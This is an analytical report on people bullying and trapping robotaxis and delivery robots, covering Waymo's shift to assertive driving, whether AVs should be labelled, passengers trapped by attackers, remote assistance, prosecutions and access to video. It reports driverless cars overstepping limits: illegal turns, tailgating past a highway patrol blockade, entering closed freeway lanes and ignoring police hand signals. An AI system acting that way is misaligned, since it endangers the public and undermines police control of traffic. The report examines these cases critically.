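Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the cars used to wait at a stop sign if another car arrived at the same time. More recently, one accelerated through a four-way stop alongside the car next to it rather than wait its turn, then changed lanes seconds later without signalling. Two others changed lanes together inside a tunnel. electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) adds that passengers noticed the cars hesitating less, passing closer to obstacles and overtaking sooner.

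Waymo's stated reason was traffic flow, not harassment. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that cars that are too passive become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. The rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic, and a human driver would go round the truck, as Waymo's cars now do.

Some riders like the result. One San Francisco woman who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos used to avoid them for trips downtown because one had sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they handle the area at least as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes alarm her by passing so close to other cars.

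It is unknown whether assertive driving has reduced exploitation. Waymo gave Bindley no figures on how often drivers cut off its cars or took the cars' turn before and after the change. The best hint is that drivers at junctions with stop signs seemed to bully Lyft's more cautious cars more than Waymo's, but the two companies drove in different places.

Assertive driving would probably have a partial effect, because it only changes who goes first when that is unclear. A driver who goes first at a four-way stop because Waymos always hesitate will lose that advantage once they stop hesitating. But the car still has to brake for somebody who walks straight out in front of it, and driving assertively won't help it get past a person or a traffic cone already in the way.

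The drawbacks of pushing back are easier to find than the benefits, but both are hard to measure. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. A San Francisco resident repeated a friend's account of a Waymo that slowed at a stop sign but didn't fully stop. Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop.

Official records can't show whether moving violations have increased, because California police could not cite a car without a driver when Bindley was writing. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports 8,309 tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, but all of them were for illegal parking, which is a separate problem from pushing in.

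Waymo also reported that, over roughly 100 million driverless miles, its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. That is a strong safety record, but it combines recent miles with miles from when the cars drove more timidly, so it doesn't show whether the new driving style is as safe as the old one.

Complaints about the cars' behaviour continued in 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that on 10 November a camera filmed a Waymo trying to get round highway patrol cars on Interstate 280.

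Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The more assertive programming may not have caused either fault, since a car can also misread a hand signal or a lane closure.

The police cases show a risk for any company that wants its cars to be harder to stop. Software that becomes better at getting past a prankster blocking the lane may also become better at getting past a police officer directing traffic, unless it can reliably tell them apart. A uniform helps, but road workers, crossing guards and bystanders at a crash may also need to hold back traffic, and some of them have no uniform.

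More forceful cars also make crossing worse for people who were not exploiting them. The pedestrian who noticed a Waymo accelerate as soon as he had cleared its bonnet was using a crosswalk, and he told Bindley that he preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly. People who walk slowly could be affected most. A good version of this policy would make the cars go sooner when it is their turn, but wait as long as they do now when somebody else has priority. That is harder to program than making them more forceful in general.

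### Hiding what the car is

People can single out AVs only if they can recognise them. In 2016 Volvo planned to lease 100 unmarked self-driving XC90s to customers in London from 2018. Erik Coelingh, a senior technical leader at the company, explained why they would be unmarked in an interview quoted in Discover's *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars*: "I'm pretty sure that people will challenge them if they are marked." He expected drivers to brake hard in front of the cars or put themselves in the way. Marketplace's *Volvo is leaving its driverless cars unmarked to avoid bullying* (2016) linked his worry to the London School of Economics survey of European drivers.

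Coelingh was less certain than the headlines suggested. IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying* reports that he didn't know how drivers would react and would find it interesting to compare marked and unmarked cars.

Later research gives his plan some support. The surveys by Peng Liu and his colleagues suggest that people excuse aggression towards an AV more readily when something reminds them that the victim is a machine, and an ordinary-looking car doesn't remind them. On the Dutch test road, a fake sensor and a sticker were enough to make drivers accept smaller gaps.

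Concealing that a car is autonomous would also make pedestrians unsure again whether it will stop, which would discourage them from stepping off the kerb. Yvkoff (2016), in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, connected Volvo's plan with Adam Millard-Ball's point that people must be able to identify an AV before they can exploit it.

This protection could last for a surprisingly long time. Suppose human drivers fail to stop for one pedestrian in 1,000, AVs always stop, and nobody can tell the two apart. If 90% of cars are AVs, the chance that the next car won't stop is

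0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. For somebody who considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds, stepping out has an average cost of 100 seconds, and it might save one or two. Under these assumptions, stepping out to save one second wouldn't pay until about 99.9% of cars were AVs. The hidden AVs would in effect be relying on the carelessness of the remaining human drivers to keep pedestrians out of the road, which is not an attractive basis for a safety policy.

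Concealment is mostly impractical for robotaxis. The driver's seat is empty, and on Waymo's cars the sensors stand out on the roof. Riders also have to find the right car, and Tran and colleagues note that Waymo introduced a rooftop display in 2020 to help them. Concealment works best for a privately owned car with somebody behind the wheel, which is what Volvo had in mind.

The argument for labels is that other people can use the information. A driver who knows the car in front is automated can leave room in case it brakes for something a person would have driven past. Pedestrians can know not to wait for a nod from the driver. Labels also matter to people who object to companies testing AVs around them without their consent. Secretly automated cars would have confirmed the worst suspicions of San Francisco's protesters.

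Labelling a car as an AV helps only if people know what to expect from it. In the British simulator study, drivers made more false starts when AVs were easier to recognise, so some drivers apparently recognised the cars but couldn't predict what they would do.

### What an AV should display

Designers can go further than a label and fit the outside of the car with lights, screens or speakers that signal what it is about to do. Tran and colleagues reviewed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025 on such displays. Researchers mostly agree that an AV needs some way to communicate with people nearby. They also tend to agree that a display should describe what the car is doing rather than give instructions, because an instruction to cross meant for one pedestrian might reach several.

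Researchers disagree about whether the displays are necessary. Critics argue that people already judge a car by its movement and may come to rely too heavily on a light. Supporters answer that movement can be ambiguous and that a display can replace some of what eye contact used to provide. The results depend partly on the method. Virtual-reality experiments tend to find clear benefits, while tests with physical prototypes and hidden drivers have produced more mixed results.

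Exploitation is a small part of this literature. The review found 14 studies that dealt with malfunctions, misleading signals, excessive trust and other negative effects, and 13 on familiarity and repeated exposure. Yet a light showing that a car has detected a pedestrian and is stopping removes the doubt that makes an opportunist wait. In the Spanish crosswalk experiment, people facing a virtual car crossed sooner when a green light showed that it had detected them. Such a light is as useful to somebody who wants to walk out mid-block as it is to a nervous pedestrian with the right of way.

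A car could use one light to show that it is driving itself, so that drivers behind know what to expect, and a second signal to confirm that it will stop. The second signal could appear only where pedestrians have priority. Someone trying to exploit the car elsewhere would then know that it was automated but get no confirmation that it would stop. The car would probably still stop, and regular pedestrians would learn this, so restricting the second signal would at best slow exploitation.

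The reviewers report that earlier reviews called for research on how being able to recognise an AV affects pedestrians, including the effects of visible sensors, "self-driving" stickers and a safety driver. This is close to the comparison Coelingh wanted in 2016.

Regulators may settle whether AVs should be recognizable before researchers do. According to Tran and colleagues, Singapore's rules for AV trials provide for distinctive lighting that shows when a vehicle is driving itself, China has drafted a standard for similar lamps, and the engineering body SAE recommends them. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise ones. Where such lamps become compulsory, carmakers will not be able to hide their AVs among ordinary cars, whatever the evidence on bullying shows.

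## Trapped passengers, remote staff and the law

Harassing a robotaxi is most dangerous when somebody is inside it. If someone blocks the car by standing in front of it, the passenger can only wait, call for help or get out among the harassers.

### Riders who couldn't leave

In September 2024, a man walked up to a Waymo at a red light on Mission Street in San Francisco and stood in front of it. He left and came back with a second man, and they demanded the phone number of the woman inside, who gave her name as Amina V. She repeatedly told them to move and said they were holding up traffic.

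The car stayed put, and its screen showed a message like "We will help you shortly." KQED reports that the exchange lasted a few minutes. When the men moved, the car still didn't go. Amina pressed the support button, staff asked whether she was all right, and the car set off. The staff offered to involve the police, but she declined. She was late for a hair appointment and mainly wanted to get there.

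The men didn't cause the last part of that delay, since they had already moved. A taxi driver would have left as soon as the road was clear. Restarting the car sooner is probably the easiest improvement a company could make, because it doesn't require driving near anyone.

A passenger can sometimes negotiate with people who want something from them, but has much less to offer somebody who objects to the car itself. Doug Fulop was in the Waymo that the "anti-robot" man attacked in January 2026, and giving that attacker a phone number would probably not have satisfied him.

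Late at night, two vandals attacked a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson while it was stopped at a traffic light on an empty road in San Francisco's Marina district. The AI Incident Database's *‘They’re going to kill me’* (2026) dates the attack to 9 May 2026. The vandals shattered the windscreen while Watson sat in the front passenger seat. Barmann reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes, and that Watson could neither honk the horn nor get customer service to move the car. He thought his life was in danger. He later asked Waymo for the car's video of the attack, and the company refused.

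Attacks on occupied cars also happen in daylight and on busy streets. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a man who tried the door handle of a car stopped at Market and Sanchez streets and pulled out a knife when the rider yelled at him. The rider stayed inside with the door closed, and the man shrugged and walked away.

Amina told KQED that she was still a fan of AVs and might ride in one again. A serious crash in her childhood had left her anxious about driving. The Los Angeles County survey suggested that other women see the empty driver's seat as protection. Without a driver, there is one fewer possible attacker, but the passenger also loses the person best placed to get her away from other attackers.

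Waymo called situations like Amina's "exceedingly rare" when it was giving about 100,000 rides a week. Even if attackers trapped a passenger on only one ride in a million, a company giving 400,000 rides a week would have about 21 such cases a year.

### When stopping is not the safest choice

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, question whether the minimal risk condition, usually a stop, really minimises risk. The argument for stopping is that a car that moves less is less likely to hit anything, but this assumes everyone nearby can adapt to a stationary vehicle. The paper lists 11 incidents, drawn from news reports and public records, in which an AV caused trouble, mostly by stopping.

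In Austin, Texas, an AV stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the AV out of the way. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time on North Beach's narrow streets and couldn't clear the road.

The paper covers emergency scenes, traffic and disabled people's access to the cars, and none of its 11 incidents is an attack on a passenger. Its argument also applies to attacks, and may be stronger there. Stopping reduces the risk of a crash, but it also gives an attacker more time with the passenger, and an attacker is very unlikely to adapt helpfully to a stationary car.

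The worst injury on the list shows the danger of the opposite mistake, which is moving when the car should stay still. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a Cruise robotaxi. Tandon and colleagues blame the robotaxi's sudden stop for making things worse, but the car then tried to pull over to a supposedly safer position at the side of the road. It had not detected that the woman was underneath, and it dragged her about 6 metres. Any rule that lets a car drive away from an attack has to prevent it from dragging someone like this.

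### Driving away

A car can creep safely if it has some room. At 3 kilometres per hour, with a half-second reaction time and good grip, it stops in about half a metre. It could edge towards a gap and still stop for somebody who steps into its path a metre ahead.

The safety margin disappears once a person is touching the car. Someone leaning on the bonnet can slip under a wheel, and someone holding a door handle can be dragged. The sensors may also be least reliable then. San Francisco prosecutors accuse one man of putting a cone over a Waymo's sensors and, in a separate incident, damaging the sensor on top of another. A car with a broken sensor may be unable to tell whether the attacker has stepped back or fallen.

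A frightened human driver might push through people blocking the car, and a court could decide afterwards whether that was reasonable. A company has to write its rule beforehand, and the rule will apply to every car in the fleet, including one with a confused old man leaning on it. It is hard to see how a company could justify letting a car move while somebody is touching it, or while its sensors can't rule that out.

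Reversing has the same problem behind the vehicle, and it also requires an empty road there. Amina's car apparently had traffic waiting behind it. Watson was on an empty road, so his car might have been able to reverse or go through the red light if it had reacted before the vandals reached it.

Amina, Watson and the rider who encountered the man with the knife were all at traffic lights. Attackers can take advantage of a red light without knowing anything about software, because every law-abiding car stops there. But a human driver who saw two men running at the car on an empty street would probably run the light. A remote assistant could be allowed to approve this after checking the cameras for cross traffic. The danger is that a building or parked truck could hide a fast-approaching car, and the assistant would have only seconds to look.

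Remote driving would give staff more options than advising the car does. Tandon and colleagues describe systems with a 360-degree camera view, a wheel, pedals and a headset that lets the operator hear outside sounds. They also warn about connection delays. With a quarter-second delay, a car moving at 10 miles per hour, the limit for Tesla's remote staff, travels 1.1 metres before the operator sees a change. At 3 kilometres per hour, it travels only about 20 centimetres. Slow remote driving could get a car out of a half-open space, but a person pressed against the bumper is as much at risk from a remote driver as from the software.

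Amina suggested keeping the cars out of the Tenderloin and parts of the South of Market district to avoid the trouble. That would deny the service to everyone who lives there, and it wouldn't have helped Watson in the Marina. Routing cars around a known street takeover would disrupt residents much less.

### Giving the passenger a control

A company can't give every rider a button that overrides the software's caution around pedestrians and makes the car drive off, because some riders could use it dangerously. In July 2026 a Waymo representative told police in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, that two riders looked drunk on the car's internal camera and were firing what appeared to be a gun out of the window. They were teenagers with toy guns, according to *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (Katsuyama, 2026).

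A safer control would give the car a new goal but keep its rules about what it may hit. Pressing it could close the windows, lock the doors, connect the rider to a person at once, and tell the car to leave by the first clear path instead of waiting for a routine check. Tandon and colleagues review software that turns spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb" into a planned path, and they want the car to check that each instruction is feasible, lawful and safe before following it. "Get me out of here" would fail that check while somebody was blocking the car but pass as soon as they moved, the point at which Amina's car stayed still.

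Waymo's new feature that lets riders honk is a smaller step. Honking might have brought people to their windows in the Marina. It could also enrage somebody already breaking the glass, so the rider should decide whether to honk.

### Calling the police

Waymo tells threatened riders to call 911. The company told KQED that its support agents are available around the clock and coordinate closely with the police.

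In San Mateo, staff contacted the police about what they saw on camera. In Amina's case, staff asked her first, which was reasonable because the men had gone. When somebody is smashing the windscreen, asking permission wastes time, and the rider may not be able to talk. A remote worker can send the police the car's exact location and describe the attackers while the rider focuses on staying safe.

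The San Mateo call also shows the risk of relying on a remote worker's interpretation of video. Officers went to the car with reason to believe that the people inside were drunk and had a gun, and a mistake in that situation can get someone shot. Staff should probably tell dispatchers how sure they are, rather than report a toy as a weapon or excited football fans as a mob.

Once officers reach the car, they need a way to take charge of it. A Colorado State Patrol captain told Denver7 that a Waymo pulls over for lights and sirens and unlocks itself, and a trooper can then press a help button inside to talk to the company. This seems well suited to a traffic stop, but in an attack an automatic unlock could let in the wrong person, so staff would need to see who was at the door before the car unlocked. Software can help only to a degree. One system that Tandon and colleagues cite recognised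 traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, but that was in controlled conditions, and an attacker could wear a high-visibility vest to pass as a traffic controller.

Faster contact won't always be enough. Police would have had to reach Watson within ten minutes of the first blow to interrupt the attack. The other measures have to protect passengers until police arrive.

### Thirty eggings in Denver

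Waymo started carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026. Over the next few months, a man repeatedly stopped his car in front of its robotaxis. According to a police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he placed orange cones around the robotaxi so that it couldn't move, threw eggs at it and drove away.

Waymo counted at least 30 of these attacks, and a company investigator reported seven of them to the police. The company took the cars out of service and spent about $2,000 on cleaning, but found no permanent damage. The cleaning cost about $67 per attack if the total covers all 30, or $286 if it covers only the seven reported to the police.

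The district attorney's office initially declined to bring charges. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," its spokesman, Matt Jablow, told The Denver Post. Prosecutors called it a civil matter. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Jablow later told Denverite the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office on a legal way to "make this behavior stop". On 3 December, Stumpf wrote that officials were still deciding whether the man had committed a crime worth prosecuting.

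Waymo disputes the claim that there was no damage, since it paid for cleaning and lost the use of its cars. The objection is fair, because few people would say that nothing had happened to a graffitied wall, even if scrubbing left it undamaged.

The prosecutors at first considered only the eggs. The man also trapped vehicles on public streets about 30 times, which would be a nuisance even if he had thrown nothing. Colorado has offences that seem to fit better than vandalism, including obstructing a street and knowingly throwing a missile at a vehicle, whether or not it causes damage. These offences are minor, but a minor charge is often enough to identify a person and bring them before a judge.

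The man has been surprisingly hard to identify. Police have photographs and video of him and know which car he used, but the Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers, which Tangermann takes as a hint that the man resents driverless taxis. The company presumably knows who had the car on each date, but investigators have much less power to demand that information if prosecutors don't think a crime took place.

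### Which charges protect whom

California, where most of the occupied-car cases took place, has several offences that could apply to someone who traps a robotaxi, and they protect different things.

| Offence | What it requires | Empty car | Car with a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | Malicious damage or graffiti | Applies | Applies, with the car's owner as the victim |
| Obstructing free movement | Wilfully and maliciously blocking a person in a public place | Protects only people held up nearby | Protects the passenger |
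| False imprisonment | Unlawfully taking away a person's liberty | Doesn't apply | Applies if the passenger had no safe way to leave |

Standing in front of an empty car without damaging it is therefore hard to prosecute, unless it holds up other people. With a passenger inside, the same act can be a felony if it amounts to false imprisonment through violence or menace. A defendant might argue that the passenger could have got out. That argument would be weak in Watson's case, because the people breaking the windscreen were right outside. It would be a little stronger in the case where two men wanted the passenger's phone number and did not touch the car, though few women would have thought it safe to get out.

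Prosecutors have charged only vandalism even when a passenger was in the vehicle. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) describes four incidents involving a 45-year-old man. In the last, on the afternoon of 11 August 2025, he allegedly yelled incoherently at an occupied Waymo, stamped on its windscreen about five times, then jumped on it with both feet and caved it in. All four charges were for vandalism and differed mainly in whether the damage exceeded $400, though the amount of damage is a poor measure of the danger to the passenger.

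San Francisco police did much the same with Watson, recording the attack as "malicious mischief". Barmann was surprised that they didn't at least treat it as felony vandalism. The classification also limited the investigation. Barmann reports that the police couldn't seek a warrant for Waymo's video unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. If the police had recorded a crime with Watson as the victim, the investigation would have depended less on what Waymo wanted.

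### Does prosecution stop anyone?

Prosecution has kept some suspects off the street, which prevents them from attacking vehicles whether or not the risk of punishment deters them. The man charged over the Tenderloin tyre-slashings in 2024 was also accused, in another case, of stabbing the tyres of a Waymo in a three-car convoy. A judge ordered him held without bail, according to the San Francisco District Attorney (2024).

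The threat of prosecution may not deter some attackers. The 45-year-old man who allegedly attacked the four cars in 2025 was free at the time while awaiting trial in other felony cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo. If the allegations are true, an earlier arrest for similar conduct didn't deter him. Someone who yells incoherently while jumping on a car may not be thinking about the likely sentence.

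Prosecution is more likely to deter people who weigh the consequences, such as a driver who makes a habit of trapping cars or a group filming a stunt. But it will deter them only if they believe they'll be caught. In Denver, the most persistent known offender had been active for about three months, and nobody had identified him.

Waymo can also sue people it can identify. In 2024 it brought civil cases in San Francisco over the tyre-slashings and against a driver it accused of crashing into one of its cars. Compensation was probably not the main purpose. Seventeen tyres at a little over $400 each come to about $7,000, which would cover little of a company's legal bills even if the defendant could pay it. A court order to stay away from the cars could be more useful, particularly in Denver, because violating one is punishable even if a thrown egg doesn't damage the paint.

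Passengers could also bring claims against the attackers or the company. The expert interviewed by Gazetteer SF after the knife incident warned about liability. A court would have difficulty deciding what the company should have done. Staying still follows the industry's most widely accepted safety rule, and if the car drove off and broke an attacker's leg, the attacker would have a claim too.

### Laws written for these machines

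Laws about AVs and delivery robots mostly regulate the companies. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly covers authorising self-driving vehicles, licensing the operators of those without a driver, and deciding who is responsible when a vehicle breaks the rules. Older offences apply more obviously to people who interfere. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to put something on a road, or to interfere with a motor vehicle, where any reasonable person could see that this was dangerous. The same Act also makes it an offence to get on to a vehicle without a good reason, as several of the attackers in San Francisco did.

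The requirement of obvious danger would probably exclude the mildest cases, such as putting a cone on the bonnet of a parked robotaxi, which endangers hardly anyone. But using a cone to stop an occupied car in a fast lane at night could easily get someone killed.

Delivery robots have an odder legal position. Pennsylvania treats them as pedestrians for traffic purposes, which determines where they may travel but doesn't give them a pedestrian's protection from harassment. Criminal mischief, the likely charge against Philadelphia's robot vandals, applies to property damage. The retired professor Carolyn Marvin blocked a robot without touching it, which is much closer to what the man in Denver did with his cones than to vandalism. He was not arrested, but she was, even though the robot she blocked was only carrying someone's lunch.

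Legislators could close the gap with a specific offence of deliberately immobilising an AV, but it would have to be narrow. A law against "interfering" with robotaxis could catch a pedestrian who uses a crosswalk slowly, a wheelchair user who gets stuck, or a bystander who stops a car from driving into a crash scene. Limiting the offence to people who trap an occupied vehicle, or who repeatedly immobilise empty ones, would exclude most of these cases. It would still cover protesters who repeatedly put cones on empty cars, and a legislature should decide openly whether to criminalise this rather than leave it to how prosecutors interpret "damage".

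### Who gets the video

Robotaxis film nearly everything that happens to them. Their recordings are a large part of why prosecutors could bring 17 charges over the Tenderloin tyre-slashings. In other cases, such as the East Hollywood attack that MyNewsLA reported, a witness's call was enough for an arrest. The recordings matter most when there are no witnesses, such as late at night on an empty road.

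Making that video easy to get would also reduce the privacy of people who have nothing to do with an attack. If 4,000 cars each spent ten hours a day on the road, they would record 40,000 hours of video a day, including the faces of everyone who walked past. Police who could search the whole fleet's recordings without a judge's approval could trace where an ordinary person had been all week. Some of the protesters fear this, so sharing video more widely could give some vandals more reason to attack, even if it deterred others.

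A ten-minute recording from the car under attack intrudes on privacy much less than a search of footage from the whole fleet. It shows people at the scene of an apparent crime, and the passenger has already seen most of it. Waymo could automatically keep such recordings whenever a rider reports an attack, give the police the relevant minutes when they present a warrant, and give the rider a copy with bystanders' faces blurred.

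Waymo refused Watson's request, saying he had no proper legal justification for it. That is a sensible answer to a stranger asking for video of a public street, but it is much harder to defend when the person asking was a customer in the car. The only recording Amina had of what happened to her was the one she made on her own phone, a few feet from the men who were demanding her number.
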